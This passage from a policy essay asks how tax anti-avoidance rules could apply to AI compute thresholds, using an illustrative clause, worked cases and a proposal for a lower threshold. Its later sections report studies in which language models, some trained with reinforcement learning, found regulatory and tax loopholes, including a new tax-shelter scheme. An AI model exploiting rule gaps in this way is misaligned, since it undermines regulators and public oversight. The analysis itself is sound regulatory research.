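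The draft's national figures add to the doubt, because they suggest that a GAAR raises corporate tax revenue by 0.6% to 0.7% of GDP. Rich countries typically collect about 3% of GDP in corporate tax, so this would be an increase of around a fifth, far more than raising the corporate tax rate by two percentage points would produce. The estimate probably includes the effects of other reforms or economic growth. It seems believable that a GAAR raises revenue, but the size of the increase is uncertain.

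*The effect of the general anti-avoidance rule on corporate tax avoidance* (Leung, Richardson and Taylor, 2019) followed 517 Chinese companies from 2006 to 2010 and found less avoidance after China's GAAR took effect in 2008. But China rewrote its whole corporate tax law at the same time, so the study cannot separate the GAAR's effect from those of the other changes.

### The American rule that the IRS hardly used

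Congress put the economic substance doctrine into the tax code in 2010, and its forecasters expected the change to raise about $4.5 billion over ten years, according to PolitiFact's *Require economic justification for tax changes*. No study appears to have measured how much it raised.

The law seemed to worry tax advisers at first. Leaked contracts obtained by the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) show that PwC and Deloitte disclaimed responsibility for clients' penalties under it. Then in July 2011 the IRS division for large businesses issued a directive requiring its agents to analyse more than two dozen factors before asking an executive for approval to use the doctrine. ICIJ found that the directive copied three sentences from a letter in which tax lawyers had asked for restrictions. One former IRS lawyer said the doctrine was "a dead letter" for about a decade,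 and a contributor to the tax lawyers' letter wrote in 2018 that the doctrine had arguably lost any deterrent effect.

An internal memo requiring approval was enough to keep the IRS from making much use of the penalty Congress had enacted. The IRS dropped the requirement in 2022, but Proskauer's *Economic substance doctrine, penalty lie in wait for taxpayers* reported in December 2025 that the agency still seldom sought the penalty, partly because it had lost so many experienced examiners.

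### Delay, uncertainty and bargaining

GAAR disputes are slow and can delay ordinary legislation. International Tax Review reports that Canada's finance department sometimes waits to see whether the courts will resolve a problem before recommending a change in the law, so a loophole may stay open for years.

The results are also hard to predict. In *DAC Investment Holdings*, the Canadian Tax Court took 57 pages to analyze whether a company had abused the rules by moving its legal home abroad before selling shares. The Federal Court of Appeal unanimously reached the opposite conclusion in early 2026. Blakes' *The first five FCA tax decisions of 2026* (2026) cites this as evidence of how uncertain GAAR litigation is. However, Cowx and Kerr's draft found that companies' effective tax rates became less volatile after a GAAR. That may mean that companies gave up their riskiest schemes, but volatility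 is a poor measure of how much they spent on legal advice. The result also disappeared in some of the draft's alternative tests.

Uncertainty gives a tax authority bargaining power. Suppose a company has a 30% chance of losing a dispute over $10 million in tax. Ignoring legal fees, its expected loss is $3 million. If the authority adds a 40% penalty, the expected loss rises to $4.2 million, so the company should be willing to pay more to settle even though its case is no weaker. According to Proskauer, the IRS sought the penalty after several audits and then conceded it in litigation in 2025, sometimes because of procedural mistakes. It has also raised the doctrine for the first time after the taxpayer had sued. Nobody seems to publish figures on how often the threat alone produces a settlement. Companies can also gain bargaining power, since, as Cowx and Kerr note in their draft, they may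 claim extra doubtful deductions in order to trade them away.

A GAAR may also discourage investment. Cowx and Kerr, in *Anti-tax avoidance rules and the real effects on foreign direct investment*, a 2026 draft, studied 12 occasions on which an OECD or G20 country adopted or strengthened one. Over the next two years, foreign investment in those countries grew 9.7 to 11.6 percentage points more slowly than in countries that had not yet made such a change. The result held when they excluded reforms that coincided with other anti-avoidance rules, and when they excluded money merely passing through shell companies. However, the study covered only 12 reforms and the two years after each, and some of the investment may have gone to other countries.

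### Bunching below a threshold

When crossing a threshold is costly, more companies than expected end up just below it, which economists call bunching. They measure it by counting the companies in narrow bands of size or profit, then fitting a smooth curve to the bands away from the threshold. If the curve predicts 200 companies in the band just below the threshold and there are 300, the excess is 100, or 50%. Economists can use the excess to estimate how far companies moved to get below the threshold.

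Devereux, Liu and Loretz did this with British company tax returns in a 2014 article. In the years they studied, the tax on an extra pound of profit rose from about 20% to about 33% once a company's profit passed £300,000. They used the bunching at that point to estimate an elasticity of 0.13 to 0.17, so a company reports 1.3% to 1.7% less profit when the share it keeps of each extra pound falls by 10%. By that estimate, the jump at £300,000 reduces reported profit by a little under 3%, or about £8,000.

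Britain already had an aggregation rule at that threshold. Companies under common control had to share the £300,000 between them, so an owner gained nothing by splitting a business in two. Companies still bunched at the threshold, because the rule did not stop a single company from reporting slightly less profit, for instance by paying its directors more. Businesses do seem to split when it gets them under a limit. Onji found in 2009 that Japanese companies clustered below a size limit in Japan's new value added tax, apparently because large firms had incorporated parts of their business separately.

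Thresholds for oversight have the same effect as thresholds for tax. Spain monitors companies more closely once their revenue passes €6 million, and Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez (2018) showed that companies bunch just below that figure. Companies can gain by staying below such a threshold. Tuinsma, De Witte and colleagues (2023) studied an EU rule that makes multinational groups with revenue above €750 million report their activities country by country, and estimated that the requirement raised effective tax rates near the threshold by 5 to 6 percentage points. This estimate is reliable only if groups cannot easily choose which side of the threshold they are on.

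Few studies have tested whether anti-avoidance rules reduce bunching. A good study would measure bunching before and after a country introduced an aggregation rule or a general anti-avoidance rule, ideally alongside a similar threshold that had neither. The British case suggests that an aggregation rule would reduce splitting but do little about companies that lower their reported figures.

### A few dozen developers instead of millions of taxpayers

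The bunching method needs thousands of companies to draw a smooth curve, so it would not work for AI models. If a regulator expected two models just below 10^25 FLOP and found four, that would be weak evidence of avoidance, because chance would produce four or more about one time in seven. But while no tax authority can examine every company that reports a profit of £299,000, a regulator with a few dozen developers can examine each of them and ask why one cut its training data shortly before a run.

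Case law on AI rules would also develop much more slowly than tax case law. Fewer than 5% of the cases that went to Canada's GAAR committee by 2013 reached a court decision. At that rate, disputes over 20 AI models would produce about one judgment. Canada's government needed years of litigation before it started winning more often than it lost, and an AI regulator might never have enough cases to learn from. It also couldn't use an opinion on one mass-marketed scheme to settle hundreds of similar cases, the way HMRC can.

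The effect on foreign investment probably does not carry over directly to AI rules. A company can escape a country's GAAR by putting its next subsidiary elsewhere, but the EU's duties apply to models placed on its market, wherever they were trained. To escape them, a developer would have to make the much bigger sacrifice of giving up its European customers.

The findings about burden of proof and enforcement look more useful. Large AI developers resemble the well-advised companies that responded most to a general anti-avoidance rule. A regulator would find it harder to prove what a developer would otherwise have trained than to make the developer explain its decisions. The American experience with enforcement applies even more strongly to a small field, since a few dozen developers will soon notice if the regulator never uses its power.

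## Applying a general anti-avoidance rule to training compute

The clause below illustrates what a general anti-avoidance rule for a compute threshold might look like. It does not come from any statute or bill. It assumes a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, a regulator that can demand training records, and a published set of reference models about as capable as those the threshold is meant to cover.

### An illustrative clause

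1. **Arrangement.** This section applies to one or more steps in developing a general-purpose AI model, including steps that different persons take under an agreement or understanding.
2. **Benefit.** An arrangement produces a benefit if, because of it, a duty that depends on the compute threshold does not apply or applies later. The comparison is with the model that the developer would reasonably have trained if the threshold did not exist.
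3. **Purpose.** Judging by the plans, timing and engineering of the arrangement, obtaining that benefit was one of its main purposes.
4. **Abuse.** On the regulator's published tests, the resulting model is at least as capable as a reference model. Reducing the compute needed for a given capability is not in itself an abuse.
5. **Consequence.** The regulator may treat the model as if it were above the threshold. The duties then apply, from the date of the decision, to whoever places the model on the market. No penalty applies to earlier conduct.
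6. **Safeguards.** The regulator must prove points 1 to 4 and obtain an opinion from an independent expert panel. It must answer requests for advance rulings within 30 days.

The purpose test has the same low threshold as those the UK, Canada and the EU use in tax. That seems tolerable here because point 4 protects developers of weaker models, whatever their motives. Point 5 is more lenient than most tax anti-avoidance rules, which now add a penalty.

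### A run handed over at 9 × 10^24 FLOP

Company A plans a training run of 1.15 × 10^25 FLOP. It stops at 9 × 10^24 and transfers the weights to Company B, which carries out the remaining 2.5 × 10^24 and sells the model. B's compute is only 28% of A's, so B is not a provider under the European Commission's one-third criterion. A argues that B was not acting on its behalf.

The clause works well here because the two companies took linked steps under an agreement, and without the threshold A would have finished its own run. The weights may help to prove this. Developers usually reduce the learning rate, which controls how much each batch of text changes the parameters, towards the end of a run. If A handed over the weights while the rate was still high, it probably designed the run to continue. Unless the companies can give another reason for the transfer, only the capability test remains,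 which the regulator can run on the finished model.

Suppose instead that A went bankrupt at 9 × 10^24 FLOP and its creditors sold the weights to B. The final model could be identical, but the clause would not apply, because the sale had an ordinary commercial purpose. An aggregation rule could count all earlier training, whoever did it, and make the seller of the final model responsible. That rule would cover both cases without an inquiry into motive.

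### A student of an unreleased teacher

A developer trains a teacher model with a trillion parameters and 10^26 FLOP, keeps it internal, and sells a student with 50 billion parameters and a total of 5 × 10^24 FLOP. To decide whether there was a benefit, the regulator has to say what the developer would otherwise have done:

- It might have sold the teacher, which is far above the threshold.
- It might have trained a small model of the same quality without a teacher. If that took three times the compute, the total would have been 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, also above the threshold.
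- It might have distilled and sold exactly the same student, in which case the threshold made no difference and there was no benefit.

The last answer is often the most believable. The student has a twentieth as many parameters as the teacher, so it costs roughly a twentieth as much to run, and companies distil models for that reason alone.

The regulator's case would be stronger if the developer had trained the teacher for this one student and then deleted it. The Apple researchers' scaling law for distillation suggests that this generally wastes compute, so the developer would have trouble giving an engineering reason for it. Without those facts, the clause would probably not apply, even if the student was as capable as a reference model. That result is right for a tax rule, which is supposed to leave ordinary business decisions alone, but less satisfactory for a safety rule, because a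 capable model is equally dangerous whatever its developer's reasons.

### A more efficient training method

Another developer needed 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train its last model. It finds a method that reaches the same capability with 9 × 10^24 FLOP. This saves about $10 million at $2 per chip-hour and also puts the new model below the threshold.

The new model passes the capability test in point 4, and the developer arguably gets a benefit, because the old method would have exceeded the compute threshold. But the developer would have wanted to save $10 million anyway, and the second sentence of point 4 protects efficiency in itself, so the clause does not apply.

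This leaves a large gap. *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, an essay from late 2024, notes that models with 8 billion parameters matched the original GPT-4 on key benchmarks 18 months after its release. An anti-avoidance clause is unsuited to a change that affects the whole industry, so the regulator needs to update the threshold or use a capability test that applies regardless of motive.

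### A run that stopped for lack of chips

The last developer planned a run of 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP on 10,000 rented chips. It stopped at 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, when the lease ended and another customer took over the chips. At the chip speed assumed earlier, it needed three more days.

It looks like avoidance, and the benefit is unusually easy to prove because the original plan was above the threshold. In the EU, the developer should already have notified the Commission. But if the lease and the owner's emails confirm the shortage, avoiding the duties was not a main purpose and the clause does not apply.

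The question is harder if the developer owns its chips. Suppose it moved them from the training run to its chatbot service because customers were waiting. The run was short of chips only because the developer chose to use them elsewhere, and the threshold may have influenced that choice. A regulator could check whether the chatbot was overloaded that week, and whether the developer later resumed the run or left the chips idle.

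| Case | Final model's total | Evidence that matters most | Likely result under the clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run handed to another company | 1.15 × 10^25 | Agreement between the companies, learning rate at the handover | Covered |
| Student of an unreleased teacher | 5 × 10^24 | Whether the teacher had any other use | Usually not covered |
| More efficient method | 9 × 10^24 | Money saved | Not covered |
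| Run stopped for lack of chips | 9.7 × 10^24 | Lease and chip records | Not covered if the shortage was real |

### Where the tax concepts fail

The idea of linked steps carries over from tax almost unchanged, but the idea of a benefit needs adapting because the developer avoids a duty rather than a tax. A tax authority that wins a case years later can collect the tax with interest and be roughly where it would have been. Once a model has been released, a regulator cannot make the developer assess its risks before release. The regulator also cannot make a proportionate adjustment, as a tax authority can when it disallows part of a deduction, because the duties apply in full or not at all.

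The counterfactual is harder to establish. In a tax case, the shares or losses exist, and the dispute is about how the law would have treated them under another arrangement. With training compute, the alternative is a model that nobody trained, and scaling laws poorly predict the particular skills it would have had. Developers also revise their plans constantly as small experiments succeed or fail, so an early spreadsheet showing 18 trillion tokens does not prove that the developer would have used them all.

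A developer could also copy the Australian company RCI and argue that, without the arrangement, it would have done nothing at all, staying out of the EU rather than accepting the duties. Australia's reform partly answers this argument, because a court could ignore the cost of the duties when choosing the alternative, as Australian courts must now ignore the tax cost. But the alternative must also have the same substance as what the developer did, and it is unclear whether a model trained on a fifth more data does.

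Drafters could avoid most of this by borrowing the UK's "double reasonableness" test. The regulator would have to show that no competent developer could reasonably have designed the run this way if the threshold did not exist. A panel of engineers could judge that without identifying the model that the developer would otherwise have trained. The handover in the first case would fail the test unless the companies had another reason for it. A compute-heavy teacher with a single student would also fail. The efficient method and the genuine chip shortage would pass.

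The test would also work when an AI system planned the run. Bruce Schneier warns in *AI doesn’t have to go rogue to break the world* (2026) that an AI may inadvertently exploit a loophole while pursuing another goal. If a developer asks an agent for the cheapest training plan, including compliance costs, the agent may plan a run of 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP even if no one at the company intended to avoid the law.

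However, the test would miss the simplest form of avoidance. A developer that trims its training data from 18 trillion tokens to 15 trillion has made a choice that any competent engineer might make. The original wording of points 2 and 3 could cover that developer, but in practice only if someone had written down the reason for the cut, which well-advised companies learn not to do.

The abuse test fits the EU better than California or New York. The AI Act separates its compute threshold (10^25 FLOP) from the reason for it (high-impact capabilities), much as Canada's Supreme Court did in *Deans Knight*. A model that has those capabilities but was trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP clearly defeats the purpose of the threshold. In the two states, the number is part of the definition, so a court would have much less basis for finding abuse at 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP unless the legislature stated the capability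 it was concerned about.

### The case for a standard

Louis Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the best-known economic analysis of the choice between the two, treats it mainly as a question of whether to work out what the law requires before or after people act. A rule takes more work to write, but a standard takes more work each time someone has to apply it or predict how it will apply. Rules are therefore better for frequent, similar conduct, and standards for rare, varied conduct. By that reasoning, the EU should use a rule for counting ordinary training compute, which every provider has to do, and a standard for unusual arrangements.

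David Weisbach's *Formalism in the Tax Law* (1999) adds a reason specific to avoidance. A simple rule gives the wrong result in some rare cases. In most areas of law this does little harm, but in tax people look for those cases and make them common. The legislature then has to add detail to the rules, but it can keep them simple if there is an anti-abuse standard in the background. Judith Freedman, who later served on the UK's GAAR study group, argued for a general principle in *Defining Taxpayer Responsibility* (2004), partly on grounds of legitimacy. Freedman thought Parliament should give judges a framework for dealing with avoidance instead of leaving them to develop one alone or relying on companies' sense of moral duty.

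There is some evidence that specific clauses lag behind new techniques in this field too. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of chips that combined high computing power with fast connections to other chips. Nvidia designed the A800 and H800 with slower connections, and the government restricted those too a year later. Nvidia then designed the H20 to fit the new limits, and in 2025 the government required a licence to export it as well. Pistillo and Villalobos propose separate adjustments for four compute-saving techniques but acknowledge others, such as compression and scaffolding (software that helps a model plan and use tools). They also quote the legal scholar Sandra Wachter's objection that a threshold "incentivizes providers to optimize models to fall under the threshold" without necessarily making them safer.

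*Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* makes a related point about proposals for data centres to identify customers who buy enough computing power to train a large model. Anyone who wanted to avoid the check could use a numerical trigger to work out how small to make each piece of a run. Splitting a run between data centres does not change the model's cumulative training compute, but it could leave each operator unaware of the total.

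Weisbach's argument is weaker for compute in one respect. *Ten Truths about Tax Shelters* (2001) argues that tax planning produces almost nothing of value to society, so deterring too much of it does little harm. Cheaper training is valuable because it saves electricity and lets smaller companies compete. An AI clause that deterred too many efforts to make training cheaper would therefore do real harm, which justifies the narrow abuse test.

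### AI systems that search for loopholes

Another argument for a standard is that AI may find gaps in written rules faster than legislatures can close them. Shapiro (2026), in *Posting Through the Singularity*, claims that machines can find loopholes before lawyers do. Researchers have tested this in several ways, with mixed results.

In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026), Liu, Mou and colleagues took 32 real sets of rules, on subjects such as drug patents and airline tickets, and removed the amendments that regulators or companies had later made to close loopholes. A fairly small open model, Qwen3-30B, proposed strategies for getting the best outcome under the old rules. A second model simulated the results and scored them, and reinforcement learning made high-scoring strategies more likely. Although nobody told the model to look for loopholes, its strategies matched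 61% of the missing amendments, and 91% of the strategies matched at least one. Strategies from four other open models matched between 46% and 52% of the amendments.

The researchers also added a rule prohibiting each successful loophole. In five of the simulations they continued this for 100 rounds, and the model kept finding new loopholes. Its later strategies often used the same underlying trick in a form that complied with the new wording.

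These results support the idea that narrow patches fail to keep up with new loopholes, but they do not show that a general clause would do better, because the experiment did not test one. The loopholes were also publicly documented, so many of them may have been in the model's original training data. Sampling many answers from the model without reinforcement learning recovered 54% of the amendments. A simulated regulator is also easier to fool than a real one, which has lawyers and can issue subpoenas.

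In *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?*, Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025) had a human expert judge the models' answers. They assembled 36 known US tax strategies and gave two models only the relevant law, the taxpayer's situation and the goal. OpenAI's o1-preview produced a fully working strategy in 11 cases and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 in seven. One of o1-preview's strategies appears to be new. An investment fund makes two opposite bets, so that one loses what the other gains, and the taxpayer takes most of the loss. Other investors then put in more money before the fund sells the winning bet, so most of the taxable gain goes to them.

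Models were much worse at recognising bad strategies. When the researchers changed a step in each of the 36 strategies so that the strategy could not work, Claude 4 still judged 20 of them legally arguable. A developer or regulator using such a model would have had to check many false leads.

Results were weaker on a harder test, in which *Legal Zero-Days* (2025) asked six leading models to find flaws that lawyers had planted in legislation. The test had nine puzzles, from Australia, the UK, India and Brazil (Diakopoulos 2026, *Legal Zero-Days as a Novel Security Risk for AI Agents*). No model found the flaw more than 10% of the time, and four of the puzzles went unsolved. The models had no search or other tools.

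All of these experiments used models well behind the best ones of December 2026, so current systems can probably do better. In November, *AIs Hacking the Law* (Schneier 2026) quoted researchers who had used language models to find a "substantial number" of apparently unrecorded vulnerabilities in German law. The researchers observe that courts neutralize most exploits through interpretation, but this is less reassuring for a compute threshold because courts cannot interpret one number to mean another.

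None of the studies tested an AI law. A compute threshold and its counting rules fill only a few pages, and large developers can already pay lawyers to study them. AI search would probably help smaller companies more, because they could get similar advice almost free. If many of these companies came up with different arrangements, Kaplow's reasoning would start to support rules again, because the regulator would have to judge each arrangement separately.

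Regulators can use the same tools first. Liu and colleagues suggest testing rules before they take effect, with human experts checking the results, and Diakopoulos urges governments to scan existing and draft legislation for loopholes. *Can AI expose tax loopholes?* (2025) describes a prototype that exposed a tax loophole by simulating what taxpayers could do under rules written as computer code. The main bottleneck was translating the law into code, which should be easier for a counting rule because it is mostly arithmetic. A legislature could test how its annex treats synthetic data or merged weights before adopting it, which would leave fewer gaps for a general clause to cover.

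### Fair notice and vagueness

A developer should be able to find out before a training run which duties will apply. The illustrative clause makes this harder because whether it applies depends on motives that the regulator will infer later and on test scores that the developer does not yet have.

In the United States, a court can strike down a law as void for vagueness if people cannot tell what it requires or if it invites arbitrary enforcement. In *Hoffman Estates* (1982), the Supreme Court upheld a local law that required a licence to sell items "designed or marketed for use" with illegal drugs. It reasoned that businesses can be expected to study the laws that affect them and may be able to ask officials what a law means. It also accepted more vagueness in laws with civil penalties than in laws with criminal ones.

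Businesses still have a right to know in advance what a rule prohibits. In *FCC v. Fox* (2012), the Court set aside decisions against broadcasters over brief swearing and nudity because the regulator had not warned them before the broadcasts that it would treat such moments as indecent. Courts also tend to read penal laws narrowly. In *Thompson/Center Arms* (1992), a case about a tax on making short-barrelled rifles, the Court resolved an ambiguity in a manufacturer's favour, partly because the same statute carried criminal penalties.

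Developers could challenge a clause that fined them for past avoidance on the ground that they lacked notice, and in the EU a fine also needs a clear legal basis. The best solution is to treat the model as covered without fining the developer for past avoidance. The developer would know what it had to do from the day of the decision and could be penalised only for ignoring it. A court might still object if the regulator's reasons were arbitrary, but the complaint about notice would be much weaker.

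Duties that apply only prospectively do as little to deter avoidance as designation does under the AI Act. For divided runs, a legislature could instead apply the duties from release, because it can define that conduct precisely enough to give fair notice, for example as two or more persons training the same model under an agreement. For kinds of avoidance that are harder to define, it is probably better to accept the lost deterrence.

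### Weak regulators and cautious researchers

A standard needs a regulator with enough staff and confidence to use it. Proving a developer's motives would take the Commission's small evaluation unit much longer than checking a compute total, and the Commission might rarely use the power, just as the IRS rarely used its economic substance penalty. Removing the fine at least stops a regulator from threatening it in weak cases to win concessions.

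Developers might also avoid efficient methods for fear that a regulator would call them avoidance. Suppose a method saves $10 million, compliance with the duties costs $3 million, and there is a 20% chance that the regulator applies the clause. If the only consequence is that the duties apply, the expected cost is $600,000 and the developer will use the method. If the regulator can also fine the developer 3% of its $10 billion worldwide turnover, the expected cost rises to about $61 million, and the developer might choose a less efficient method instead.

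Advance rulings would help, as they do in Canada, where the tax agency will tell taxpayers beforehand whether it would apply the GAAR. A developer could submit its training plan and receive an answer that bound the regulator as long as the submitted facts were true. The regulator would have to answer quickly, because the example run of 9 × 10^24 FLOP takes only three weeks and a ruling that took six months would be useless. It should also publish a summary of each ruling, without trade secrets, because there are so few court cases that these summaries would be most of the available guidance.

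The regulator could also publish safe harbours. It might promise not to apply the clause to a technique that the developer also uses on models far from the threshold, because such a technique plainly has another purpose. Another safe harbour could cover any model with a total below 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Developers could deliberately stay below that figure, but they would have to give up far more compute than by staying just under the threshold.

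An expert panel would be most useful for judging whether a training plan made engineering sense. The EU's scientific panel could provide a small group for each case. People who understand frontier training often work for a developer or hope to, so the panel would need strict rules on conflicts of interest and confidentiality. A disputed case could also easily last longer than the model's commercial life.

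### A lower threshold with an easy exemption

A legislature could instead lower the threshold and make it easy for less capable models to get an exemption. Suppose every provider of a general-purpose model above 3 × 10^24 FLOP had to report the model's training compute and its scores on the regulator's tests before release. If the scores were clearly below those of the reference models, the provider would be exempt automatically unless the regulator objected within 30 days. If they were not, the full duties would apply.

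All four models in the cases above have totals above 3 × 10^24 FLOP, so their developers would have to file. The regulator would not need to ask why A transferred its weights, what the second developer would have trained without a teacher, or whether the chip shortage was real. Any of the four models that matched a reference model would be covered before release. Under the anti-avoidance clause, probably only the first model would be covered, and only after an investigation.

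Developers would also have less reason to avoid the new threshold. A developer that wanted to use 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP would have to cut its compute by 73% to get below 3 × 10^24, compared with 9% to get below 10^25. If its model was unremarkable, staying below the new threshold would only spare it from filing a form and running some tests.

A lower threshold would require more filings. In Kumar and Manning's median forecast for the end of 2028, the number of models covered roughly doubles when the threshold falls from 10^26 to 10^25. If that pattern continued below 10^25, a threshold of 3 × 10^24 would cover about 240 models, 75 more than the present one. At three working days per filing, the additional filings would take one official about a year. The true number could be higher, because small runs may be more common than the pattern suggests, but one disputed anti-avoidance case could take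 as much time.

This approach depends heavily on capability tests, which a developer could deliberately run badly. The regulator would have to repeat some of them itself and be able to withdraw an exemption. However, the anti-avoidance clause depends on the same tests and also requires proof of purpose.

Lowering the EU's threshold would be politically difficult because France and Germany have pushed for a higher one. A delegated act might be enough to change the threshold, but an automatic exemption would need new legislation. Without that exemption, a lower threshold would impose the full duties on many ordinary models. California and New York would need new statutes both to lower the threshold and to add the exemption.

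A narrow anti-avoidance clause could still support the lower threshold. Two companies might split a run of 5 × 10^24 FLOP so that neither had to file, or a provider might publish a dataset for a week so that the compute used to generate it would not count. In both cases the regulator could ignore the artificial step and count the operations that took place, without having to imagine a model that nobody trained.
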